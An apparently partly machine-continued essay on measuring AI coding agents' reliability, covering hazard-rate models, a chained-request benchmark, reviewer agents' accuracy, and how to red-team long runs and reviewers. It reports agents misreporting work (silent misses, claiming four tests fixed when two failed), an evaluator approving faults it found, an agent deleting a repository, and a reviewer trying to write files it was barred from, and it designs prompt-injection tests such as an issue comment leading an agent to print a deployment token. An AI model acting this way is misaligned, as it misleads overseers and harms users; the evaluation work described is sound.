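where λ is the failure rate. At the 50% horizon, T50, this chance is one half, so λ = ln 2 / T50 and

S(t) = 0.5^(t / T50)

Setting S(t) equal to another success rate q and solving for t gives

T_q = T50 × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

For q = 80%, the factor is 0.322, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about 1/7 of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700.

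T50, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggests this is because long tasks consist of many steps that all have to succeed, and agents aren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

### Testing the model on Claude Opus 4.5

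A constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fairly close to the measured 15. The fit is much worse for Claude Opus 4.5. Its 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 289 minutes, which predicts an 80% horizon of 0.322 × 289 = 93 minutes, but METR's value was 27. For a 27-minute task, a constant failure rate predicts a 6% chance of failure, while METR's curve gives 20%.

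Noise could explain part of this. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* gives a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for the 50% horizon. At the lower end, a constant rate would predict 35 minutes, which is not far from 27.

The failure rate may also fall as a task goes on, so an agent that survives the early part is likely to finish. Gus Hamilton tested this with a Weibull curve, S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k = 1 and falls over time if k is smaller. His estimates of k for AI agents cluster around 0.6. Ord found them persuasive and withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). But with k = 0.6, the curve still predicts 44 minutes for Opus 4.5, and Ord wrote that he was puzzled because Hamilton's k for this model was similar to his k for other agents.

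Another explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but 30% of tasks have a half-life of 20 minutes and 70% have a half-life of ten hours. The success rate for 27-minute tasks is then

0.3 × 0.5^(27/20) + 0.7 × 0.5^(27/600) ≈ 80%

and for 289-minute tasks it is 50%. The mixture reproduces both of Opus 4.5's horizons even though the failure rate never changes within a task.

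Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curves can't rule it out. With a suitable mix of task difficulties, a curve as shallow as Opus 4.5's is compatible with a constant, falling or rising failure rate within each task.

Repeated trials can help separate these explanations. If the failure rate within a task is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is as hard as completing a two-hour task of the same kind once. If the rate falls, the two-hour task is easier, because the agent is less likely to fail in its second hour than in the first hour of a new attempt. Zhao made this comparison with METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest models on the original suite, including Opus 4.5, the evidence was against a constant or falling rate.

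That result depends on several assumptions, including that the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length. On the newer suite, it disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. Agents may also fail more on long tasks because difficulty grows faster than human time. Testing this would require running the same task at several lengths, and METR's data don't include such runs.

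Until then, a 50% horizon is a poor basis for predicting the horizon at high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

Horizons may also be shorter for everyday work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, based on OpenAI's and Google's data on internal use, that agents manage far shorter tasks there than the benchmark suggests.

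### Twenty requests in a row

METR counts only coherent tasks that people couldn't easily split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Software development often falls between a single long task and a series of independent short ones, because requests arrive separately but each depends on code from earlier ones.

Cuadron and Gupta of Amazon built BOBA-Bench to measure this kind of work. It has 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. They looked for runs of commits that changed the program and its tests together. A run became a request if the new tests failed before the developers' change and passed after it. Language models wrote the specifications from those tests, and models from three families checked them. The developers' own code had to pass every hidden test in the chain.

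The agent receives each request in a new conversation, but the repository stays as the previous request left it. After the agent submits its work, a grader in a separate container runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones. The agent doesn't see the results or know that the requests form a chain. The next request arrives even if the work was wrong.

Ten models attempted every chain eight times, using a simple agent harness called mini-swe-agent. Cuadron and Gupta report several measures:

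- Request completion is the share of requests whose tests pass when the agent submits them.
- pass@1 is the chance that the repository passes all of the chain's hidden tests after the last request. It forgives mistakes that the agent has repaired by then.
- Strict pass@1 also requires every request to pass its own tests at its own step, and no working test ever to break.
- The regression rate is the share of attempts in which some request breaks a working test, even if the agent repairs it later.
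- pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight attempts at a chain ends with everything passing.

| Model | Requests completed | pass@1 | Strict pass@1 | Regression rate | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8% | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2% | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% | 63.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2% | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% | 72.1% |
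| GLM-5.3 | 73.0% | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% | 76.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73.9% | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 77.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2% | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.8% | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.8% | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% | 60.0% |
| **Average** | **74.1%** | **51.4%** | **39.6%** | **35.2%** | **70.5%** |

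The intervals for pass@1 extend about six points in each direction, so the ranking of the models in the middle is unreliable. GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3-Flash are about two points apart on pass@1 but almost 14 points apart on pass@8. Astra tends to fail the same chains every time, while GLM-5.3-Flash's results vary more between attempts.

### What compounding explains

Cuadron and Gupta report that agents complete 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. The first figure is a success rate per request, while the second is per chain. If every request had an independent 95% chance of success, an agent would complete 20 in a row only 36% of the time. The drop from 95% to 51% therefore doesn't show that chaining makes agents worse at individual requests.

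The drop from 95% to 74% is better evidence, because both figures count requests. It probably still overstates how much worse agents get at new work, since a test the agent breaks on one request can keep failing on later ones.

Strict pass@1 is the measure to compare with a compounded failure rate. Agents failed between 3% and 6% of requests, depending on the model, and the rate didn't fall as the chain went on. With a failure rate of 4.5%, the chance of completing 20 requests without a failure is

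0.955^20 ≈ 40%

which is close to the average strict result of 39.6%. Failure rates of 3% and 6% give 54% and 29%, near the results of the best and worst models. This is Ord's constant failure rate with requests in place of minutes, and at 4.5% the half-life is about 15 requests. To pass nine chains in ten under the strict rule, an agent could fail only about 0.5% of requests.

Some chains are more likely to fail than others, though. On their first attempts, all ten models completed the same 16% of the chains, and none completed another 16%.

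### Silent misses

A silent miss is work that an agent reports as done but that fails a check the agent can't see. In BOBA-Bench, agents typically submitted their work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a miss. For nine of the ten models, the most common cause was breaking behavior that the request hadn't asked them to change. Agents also left out parts of the specification, got the logic wrong or wrote code that the program never reached. A judge model assigned these causes and no person checked them, so they are only indicative.

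Agents seldom found the mistakes later. Depending on the model, they fixed between 14% and 33% of the test failures, and the remaining faults stayed in the code that later requests built on.

Cuadron and Gupta compared results from different starting code to find out whether poor code or undetected mistakes hurt performance on those later requests. When an agent's own code had passed every hidden test, the agent did almost as well building on it as on the developers' code. The difference averaged about one percentage point, and the largest was about four.

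Building on a silent miss was much worse. The failure rate for the next request rose by 18 points on average, counting only that request's own tests. Part of the increase occurred because requests that follow a miss tend to be harder. But when agents attempted the same requests on the developers' code, they still failed 9 to 19 points less often.

Success rates also fell as failures accumulated. In the ordinary runs, the average success rate on the next request was 93.5% when it built on no failed requests, 88.3% when it built on one, 82.4% on two and 73.6% on three or more. These averages don't correct for difficulty, and a project with three failures is probably harder than most.

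### One message after a failure

In another experiment, after each failed request, the agent received a message saying only that verification had failed, and got one chance to repair its work. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points across the ten models and was within the margin of error for three of them. After a successful repair, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the code had passed the first time. A restart without the message didn't help, so the improvement came from being told that verification had failed.

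The extra round also gave the agent another chance to break something, and the regression rate rose by 3 to 9 points. Each chain needed 47 to 294 more model calls. Without the check, the median chain took 182 calls with GPT-6 Astra and 739 with GLM-5.3-Flash.

The repair round left most misses unfixed. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, repeating the bare message up to eight times raised the share of repaired misses from 30% to between 54% and 59%, with little gain after the fourth round. A single message naming the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds of the bare message.

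An imperfect check can still help. When the team wrongly rejected one correct submission in ten, completion fell by at most two points, and the work still passed after about 98% of the unnecessary repairs. Wrongly rejecting half of the correct submissions removed most of the benefit.

In these experiments, hidden tests determined when the message was sent. A developer doesn't have such tests and would have to run the program and notice the fault. In the same study, model reviewers were too unreliable to provide this check.

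### Limits of the benchmark

BOBA-Bench covers only Python, and many of its projects are small. Half had at most 424 lines of code when their first chain began. A chain of 20 requests also typically has far fewer than 20 dependent steps. In the median chain, the longest series of requests that used code from one another had six links. A large company codebase could be easier or harder.

Flaws in the specifications may have caused some misses. No person has reviewed them, and OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench show that hidden tests often require something the text leaves out. Two models tried the specifications on the developers' code and together solved 78%. The team examined the rest and either rewrote them or kept them as hard but fair.

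The models may also have seen the projects in training. Three Claude models, including the top scorer, reproduced 14% to 19% of sampled changes almost word for word. They didn't complete measurably more chains from the projects they had memorized, but the uncertainty is 12 to 18 points, so memorization could still have helped.

Finally, each request began in a new conversation. An agent that keeps notes or remembers earlier requests might catch more of its mistakes, or it might carry a false assumption into later requests. Changing the agent harness alone didn't increase the number of chains completed by the four models that also ran in Codex CLI and two other harnesses.

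### Designing a long red-team run

METR's tasks and BOBA-Bench don't include an attacker. The tester can add one by extending the token example to a chain of 20 bug fixes in one repository and putting the outsider's comment on one of the issues.

The oracle has to run after every request. If the agent prints the token at request 6 and deletes the log at request 9, the final state looks clean, but someone could have copied the token in between. A later repair may be good enough for an ordinary bug, so pass@1 is a reasonable measure of the legitimate work, but a single leak should count against the whole chain. The agent shouldn't see the oracle's verdicts unless the tester is studying the effect of feedback, as in the "verification failed" experiment.

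The test harness should also save a checkpoint after each request, containing the repository and anything else the agent can change. The tester can then repeat request 17 many times without rerunning the first 16, or try the same attack on verified and broken code. Trials from one checkpoint share whatever is unusual about it, so the tester needs checkpoints from several chains.

The attack should appear late in some chains and early in others. By request 17, the repository contains the agent's own code and possibly its mistakes, and a product that shortens long conversations may have dropped an early instruction. Late attacks aren't necessarily stronger, since injections in ToolHazard worked better near the start of a task. The tester should assign the position at random and, if the requests can be reordered, attach the comment containing the attack to the same issue each time. Delayed attacks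 are also worth testing, such as a line planted in AGENTS.md at request 2 that has no effect until a deployment at request 18.

Comparing positions takes many runs. If the token leaks in 4 of 50 chains with an early comment and 9 of 50 with a late one, the difference could easily be due to chance.

A long run also gives the agent more opportunities to exceed its authorized scope. If it does so in 1% of requests, and the requests are independent, 18% of 20-request chains will contain at least one violation. The test harness should log each violation, the request in which it happened, what the user had authorized at that point, and whether the agent harness blocked it. The scope can change between requests. For example, editing the build configuration may be the purpose of request 5 but outside the scope of request 6. The log should also include anything that outlasts the request, such as a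 background process or a new account, because agents in the 2026 incidents used what earlier runs had left behind.

The report should give, alongside the score, the limits on time, tokens and calls, the share of runs that reached them, and the median cost of a run. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether a higher score came from a more reliable agent or a larger budget. BOBA-Bench, for example, allowed unlimited model calls and two hours of tool execution per chain, and counted any attempt without a final state as a failure. A timeout isn't a silent miss, because an agent that stopped at the limit hasn't reported the work as finished.

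## Separating the implementer from the reviewer

A developer who lacks BOBA-Bench's hidden tests could instead have a second agent, the reviewer, check each change the first agent, the implementer, makes before anyone accepts it. The reviewer helps only if it notices faults that the implementer missed, which depends partly on how much the two agents have in common.

### Four arrangements

In a self-check, the implementer reviews its own work in the same conversation before it stops. Alternatively, the same model can review the change in a fresh context, without the conversation in which it wrote the code, or a different model can review it. Either of these reviewers can also get a working copy of the software and run it, instead of only reading the code.

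| Arrangement | Separate context | Separate model | Separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check | No | No | Rarely; the implementer mostly relies on its own tests |
| Same model, fresh context | Yes | No | Only if the reviewer gets more than the implementer's report |
| Different model | Yes | Yes | Only if the reviewer gets more than the implementer's report |
| Reviewer that runs the software | Yes | Either | Yes |

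Giving the reviewer a separate context keeps the implementer's assumptions out of the review, and using a separate model may bring different blind spots. If the reviewer also has separate evidence, it doesn't have to trust the implementer's account of what the program does.

A reviewer is also more independent if it can block a change rather than only comment on it, and the agent harness determines whether it can. A self-check cannot block a change, because the implementer can always decide that it has finished.

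*Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent* (Yoshimi, Terasaki and Yamada, 2026) describes a project that used most of these. Claude Code built a website that rates research software, and Codex then reviewed the repository in a fresh context, giving a concrete failure scenario for each problem. After the team fixed those problems, another review found more. In one fault from this period, when a README file failed to download, the site recorded that the project had none and lowered its score without any error message. The team also checked claims against the running site and found that dates such as "three days ago" became wrong over time because the program calculated them when it built the page.

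Separate evidence is also useful outside coding. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had automated reviewers score 117 agent-written research papers. Reviewers that could inspect the code and logs gave average scores 0.42 to 0.86 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than a reviewer that saw only the manuscript. The reviewers also differed in other ways, so access to evidence may not explain the whole difference.

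Reviewing the finished change can't prevent harm the implementer does while working. If the implementer prints the deployment token in a public build log, rejecting the change later won't make the token secret again, so that action needs a check before the agent harness executes it. A reviewer can still prevent the leak if the implementer has only added a line to the build script that would print the token in the next build.

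### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic described a system of three agents that built whole applications from prompts of one to four sentences. The planner expanded the prompt into a product specification, and the generator wrote the code one feature at a time. The evaluator clicked through the running application in a browser and checked its database.

Before work started on a feature, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as done. For one stage, which included a level editor for a game, they agreed on 27 criteria. If any of the evaluator's grades fell below a threshold, the work went back to the generator with detailed feedback. The evaluator had its own context, its own evidence and the authority to block the work, but it ran on the same model as the generator.

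At first the evaluator was a poor tester. It found real faults, then argued that they weren't important and approved the work. It also tended to test only obvious cases. The engineer who built the system read the evaluator's logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. It took several rounds of this to get reasonable grades. The post concludes that making a separate evaluator skeptical is much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

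In one comparison, a single agent and a three-agent system each built a program for making simple video games. The three-agent system cost over 20 times as much. In the single agent's version, the game didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent version was playable, although its physics were rough and a wall blocked the way through one level.

Some parts of the system became unnecessary as models improved. An earlier version had to restart the generator with a clean context because Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish when it estimated that its context was running out. Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, so the engineer dropped the restarts. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into stages and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The evaluator still found a record button that didn't record in a music program that took about four hours and $124 to make. But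 on tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, the evaluator added cost without much benefit.

This is a case report from the company that makes the model, and its author judged the results. The three-agent system also had a planner, a longer specification and a far larger budget, so the comparison can't show how much the evaluator contributed.

### Seventeen designs compared

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 ways to check an agent's work in a controlled experiment with seven models. It uses about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, with three trials per task.

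In 13 of the designs, the implementer checked its own work. It received instructions at the start, reminders during the work, or a message when it tried to finish. In the other four, a separate critic received the task and the changes in a fresh context. The critic could run its own checks in the implementer's sandbox but had no permission to edit the work. It returned its findings, and the implementer revised the work.

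The table shows the range of average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, and the cost relative to an agent without the added checks.

| Design | Terminal-Bench | Cost | SWE-bench Verified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08× | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94× |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12× | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89× |
| Message at completion | +0.7 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76× if it rejects the work | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56× if it rejects the work |
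| Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25× | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04× |

On Terminal-Bench, the critic designs were clearly better on average, but on SWE-bench Verified, the best of them was only 0.4 points ahead of the best self-check, so its main advantage there was cost. The critic was cheap because it ran on Qwen3.7-Plus, a smaller model whose output costs less than a quarter as much as that of the largest Qwen models in the study.

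One task was to rewrite a COBOL program in Python. The implementer's own tests passed, but the critic tried a transaction that took a balance below zero. The Python program wrote a minus sign, which the original record format doesn't have. The implementer reproduced the fault, fixed it and passed the hidden tests. By contrast, self-checking could do damage. On another task, an agent told to check its own work deleted a repository to test its deployment again. This removed a script the deployment needed, and the agent failed a task it had passed without the instruction.

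More review improved accuracy somewhat further. Accuracy on Terminal-Bench was 62.7% with one critic and one round of review, 65.6% with two rounds, and 66.1% with four. With four critics working in parallel, it was 65.8%. Showing the critic everything the implementer had done, rather than only the resulting changes, raised its costs by 29% to 43% and didn't consistently improve the results.

Every critic had a fresh context, a different model and access to the sandbox, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these three factors. It also measures how often the final work was right, not how often the critic was right.

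### Ten reviewers that could hardly tell right from wrong

Cuadron and Gupta measured the reviewers' accuracy. From each of the ten models in BOBA-Bench, they took 109 wrong implementations that the model had submitted as finished, and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without being told which model had written them. The reviewers could write and run tests, and could accept, reject or abstain.

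Youden's J summarizes how well a reviewer separates wrong work from correct work:

J = share of wrong work rejected + share of correct work accepted − 1

If every review ends in a verdict, J is the rejection rate for wrong work minus the rejection rate for correct work. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and a reviewer that accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin scores 0.

| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | J |
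|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 |

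Seven reviewers were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong work. The three GPT models were strict, but they rejected correct work almost as often as wrong work. GPT-6 Astra caught about 60% of the faults, which sounds useful until one sees that it also rejected 58% of the correct implementations. Overall, the reviewers were right 53% of the time. (J also counts reviews without a verdict against the reviewer, which is why GLM-5.3-Flash falls below zero.)

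The reviewers wrote tests that ran and exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews. But the wrong implementation failed these tests and its correct counterpart passed them in only 2% to 13% of pairs. Tests written by models can also reject correct code. In a separate experiment, four models wrote tests from the specifications alone, and the developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of these test suites.

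### What a weak gate does

Suppose the reviewer receives 1,000 changes and 5% of them (50) are wrong, which is close to the failure rate for single requests in BOBA-Bench. The reviewer catches 20% of the wrong changes and rejects 10% of the correct ones, so its J is 0.2 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.1.

The reviewer rejects 105 changes, of which 10 are wrong and 95 are correct. Of the 895 changes it accepts, 40 are wrong, or 4.5%. A developer who investigates every rejection will find a real problem in only about one in ten, and may soon stop checking.

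Applying the measured rates of two real reviewers to the same 1,000 changes gives these results:

| Reviewer | Changes rejected | Wrong share of accepted changes | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.0% | – |
| The example, J = 0.10 | 10.5% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.6% | 4.2% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 4.9% | 5% |

GPT-6 Astra would turn away more than half of all the work and leave the rest almost as faulty as before.

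Blocking also takes time, which matters when the implementer and reviewer share a deadline. In *LoopSkill*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three setups 30 minutes per task on problems from SWE-bench Lite. A single agent solved 14 of 20, and an implementer with an independent reviewer solved 11 of 19. A stricter system, which accepted a step only if its records matched the exact change under review, solved 7 of 19, but none of the 19 runs reached final approval. The team stopped the experiment early after seeing interim results, and the samples are small, so the exact differences are unreliable. Still, the results suggest that with a short deadline, strict gates may prevent even correct patches from reaching final approval.

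### How both results can hold

In the 17-design study, the critic gave advice and the implementer decided what to do with it. Under this arrangement, a false alarm causes some extra work but seldom ruins a correct change, as the unnecessary repairs in BOBA-Bench showed. If the critic instead accepts or rejects changes, its errors either block good work or let bad work through.

Advice can help even when it contains no information about whether the work is correct. In the 17-design study, the implementer sometimes received a completion message rejecting the work, with instructions to continue, although no separate reviewer had looked at it. Average accuracy still rose by 2.1 to 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 4.1 to 6.2 on SWE-bench Verified. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the critic could distinguish correct work from incorrect work.

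Task choice matters as well. Zhang and colleagues chose tasks that covered a range of difficulty, and on their Terminal-Bench set the models failed about 45% of the time without added checks. Take the weak reviewer from the example, and suppose that the implementer repairs half of the faults it hears about and breaks 2% of the correct work it revises needlessly. Out of 1,000 tasks:

- If 450 are wrong at first, the reviewer catches 90 and the implementer repairs 45. It also breaks about one of the 55 correct results that the reviewer flagged. Accuracy rises by 4.4 points.
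- If 50 are wrong at first, the reviewer catches 10 and the implementer repairs five. It breaks about two of the 95 flagged correct results. Accuracy rises by 0.3 points.

The same reviewer looks worthwhile on hard tasks and almost useless on easy ones. If it caught 40% of the faults instead of 20%, the gain on hard tasks would be about 9 points, within the range the 17-design study measured.

The faults may also have been harder to find in BOBA-Bench. Its most common fault was breaking behavior that the request hadn't mentioned, and a reviewer who tests only the request won't see that. Some hidden tests may have checked for things that the specification left out. Terminal-Bench tasks, by contrast, often produce something the critic can try directly, such as a server or an output file. Both groups of reviewers could run code, so access to a sandbox doesn't explain the difference by itself.

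A critic's findings are therefore worth passing to the implementer, especially when the work is hard, but the critic's approval is weak evidence that the work is correct.

### Severity, self-favoring and family

A reviewer is severe if it rejects a lot of work, whoever wrote it. It favors itself if it is more lenient toward its own work than toward other models' work. The three GPT reviewers were severe and also favored themselves. Each accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations but 37% to 52% of other models'. Each also rejected 14% to 34% of its own correct implementations and 45% to 61% of other models'.

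The reviewers weren't told who wrote the code, so this need not be favoritism in the human sense. A model that misreads a specification while writing code may misread it the same way while reviewing, so the wrong code looks right to it. Familiar solutions may also look more plausible.

However, changing the reviewer doesn't fix the underlying problem. When the GPT models reviewed work they hadn't written, they rejected more wrong work and more correct work by similar amounts, so they became stricter without becoming much better at telling the two apart. The other models favored their own work less. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong work and 75% of the others', but four of the ten models showed no clear difference.

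The evidence is less clear when the implementer and reviewer are different models from the same family. Cuadron and Gupta describe the GPT reviewers as strict with every author but themselves, which would mean they were also strict with other GPT models. In the 17-design study, the critic came from the same family as two of the seven implementers. Averaged over the four critic designs, those two gained 14.9 and 10.4 points on Terminal-Bench, more than any other model, but only 1.2 and 4.0 on SWE-bench Verified, where the average was 5.4. They also gained a lot on Terminal-Bench from simple reminders. These results don't show a consistent penalty for using the same family, but neither study was designed to measure one.

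*Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026) cites an experiment by Song in which a different model and a fresh session of the same model each found some planted errors that the other missed. If that holds more widely, using both would find more errors than either alone, but also raise more false alarms.

### What the reviewer receives

Implementers rarely volunteer the information a reviewer needs. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) gave Claude agents ten small programming tasks, either as ordinary requests or as contracts that listed the permitted files, the expected tests and the evidence to return. Three model reviewers read each report without knowing which version the agent had received.

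All 64 runs passed the hidden checks, so the contract made no difference to correctness, but it did change the reports. The share that listed the changed files with reasons rose from 7% to 93%, and the share that stated known limitations rose from 0% to 80%. Every agent described the remaining risks when the instructions required such a section, and none did otherwise. Reviewers rated the evidence 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale, while the agents used 13% more tokens and took 38% longer.

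Because every run was correct, the experiment can't show whether fuller reports help reviewers catch wrong work or make it more convincing. One agent claimed to have fixed four failing tests when only two had been failing, and two of the three reviewers noticed. Reviewers should therefore check the claims in a report against the test output and the changes.

Giving the reviewer less context can also help. In the token example, suppose the implementer follows the outsider's comment on the issue and adds a line that prints the token. A reviewer who reads the whole discussion sees a reason for that line, while one who gets only the developer's request and the changes sees an unexplained line that publishes a secret. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the reviewer the task and the changes by default, because of cost and accuracy. Resistance to injection may be another reason to do so.

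### Replacing human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents should replace people as the mandatory reviewers of most changes. Developers at large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their working time on reviews, and a change can wait more than a day for a response. As agents write more code, the queue grows. People then approve changes because the code looks plausible and the tests pass, so the review provides little assurance. An agent can read the full files, the history and the tests for every change. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code.

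Monperrus's position paper presents no new data. Much of its evidence concerns how well agents write and repair code, which doesn't establish that they can judge it. The models in BOBA-Bench completed 95% of single requests but were right in only 53% of reviews. Monperrus also cites work in which models wrote review comments comparable in quality to people's, but a model can write useful comments without reaching reliable verdicts.

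Monperrus acknowledges that a model may silently approve a fault, and that a writer and reviewer from the same family may share blind spots, and proposes requiring several independent agents to agree. Suppose three reviewers each catch 20% of faults and wrongly reject 10% of correct work, and any one of them can block a change. If their errors were independent, they would catch 49% of the faults and reject 27% of the correct work. If 5% of changes were wrong before review, 3.6% of the accepted changes would still be wrong, and more than a quarter of all changes would be blocked. The benefit would be smaller if the reviewers tended to miss the same faults.

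None of this shows that people review code better than agents. Cuadron and Gupta didn't give their pairs to human reviewers, and Monperrus cites research at Microsoft that found code review poor at catching deep faults. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same matched pairs, time and tools. Until someone does that, the evidence supports using agents as advisers more than giving them the final decision.

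The exception for high-risk changes is also harder to apply than it seems, because a high-risk change may look like routine maintenance. In the token example, the leak is a line added to a build script.

### Red-teaming the reviewer

A tester can treat the reviewer as another agent under test, with its own tasks and its own oracle.

A tester can measure what the reviewer catches by planting defects. The tester takes a correct change and introduces one fault, such as removing the check of a login token's signature. Schmalbach used that fault and another to see whether agents' new tests would detect them. Artificial faults may be easier to spot than real ones, so the test set should also include incorrect work that an implementer submitted as finished.

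Every defective change in the test set needs a correct one as a control, ideally another solution to the same request. Without controls, a reviewer that rejects everything gets a perfect score. The tester should report both rejection rates and their difference, J, then calculate what the rates imply at the fault rate expected in real use, because half of the test changes are wrong and most real changes aren't. A small test set gives only an imprecise estimate of J. If a reviewer rejects 20 of 100 wrong changes and 10 of 100 correct ones, J is 0.10, with a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 0.20. With 400 pairs and the same rates, the interval would be about 0.05 to 0.15.

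The tester can check whether the reviewer notices when it lacks what it needs for a review by leaving out a changed file, cutting off the end of a long change or supplying test results from an older version. The reviewer should report that the material is incomplete. The tester can also put a defect in the last file of a long change to check whether the reviewer read that far.

Testers can use hostile text to check whether the code under review can influence the verdict. The tester prepares two copies of a defective change that differ only in a comment, such as a claim that the security team has already approved the file. If the reviewer rejects the copy without the comment more often, the comment has influenced the verdict. As with other injections, the tester should vary the wording and location and let an adaptive attacker revise the text. If the reviewer runs the code, the program itself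 may also attack it, so the reviewer should work in a disposable copy, with no credentials and no write access to the original.

### Proof that the review took place

A review can also fail before the reviewer assesses the answer. Xu and Chen studied this with software that sends one provider's finished answer to another provider's agent. In a pilot that involved no code changes, Codex and Claude reviewed each other's answers to questions about a real codebase. Eight of the 20 paired turns (40%, 95% interval 19% to 64%) produced at least one finding that mattered.

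In the pilot, Claude found something important in two of ten answers by Codex, and Codex found something important in six of ten answers by Claude. These counts don't show that Codex is the better reviewer, because the tasks and their order differed, and a single Claude model decided which findings mattered. The pilot also didn't measure how many faults the reviewers missed.

Xu and Chen's more useful findings are three faults in the software around the reviewers. They simulated reviews in which only part of a 300,000-character input arrived: 1%, 50%, 99%, or all but one character. An earlier version of the software counted all four as complete because the reviewer had returned a clean verdict each time. The second fault let a review count as complete even though someone had cancelled it while its process was shutting down. The third let a review count as complete even though the reviewer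 had crashed, as long as it had already produced a well-formed verdict. The team repaired all three, and the repaired versions passed the same tests.

They found the third fault after they had begun collecting data for a larger study. The software hadn't recorded whether each reviewer process ended normally, so they couldn't tell which reviews the fault had affected. They set aside 25 completed observations and two pending ones and started over.

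Xu and Chen also asked the reviewers to modify files, although reviewers are supposed to have read-only access. Claude had no writing tools in this setup. Codex tried to write in all five of its trials, and every attempt failed. None of the ten repositories changed, but in Codex's case only the restrictions prevented it. (Xu develops the software, and the tests covered one version of each product.)

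The agent harness should therefore record, for every review:

- a hash of the material sent, and confirmation that all of it arrived;
- the model that actually did the review, as the provider reports it;
- the start and end times, and whether the process ended normally;
- the verdict in a fixed format, with the evidence for each finding;
- any attempt by the reviewer to change the work.

If any of the first four is missing, the harness should record that no valid review took place. Counting such a case as a review with no findings would make both the implementer and the reviewer look better than they are.
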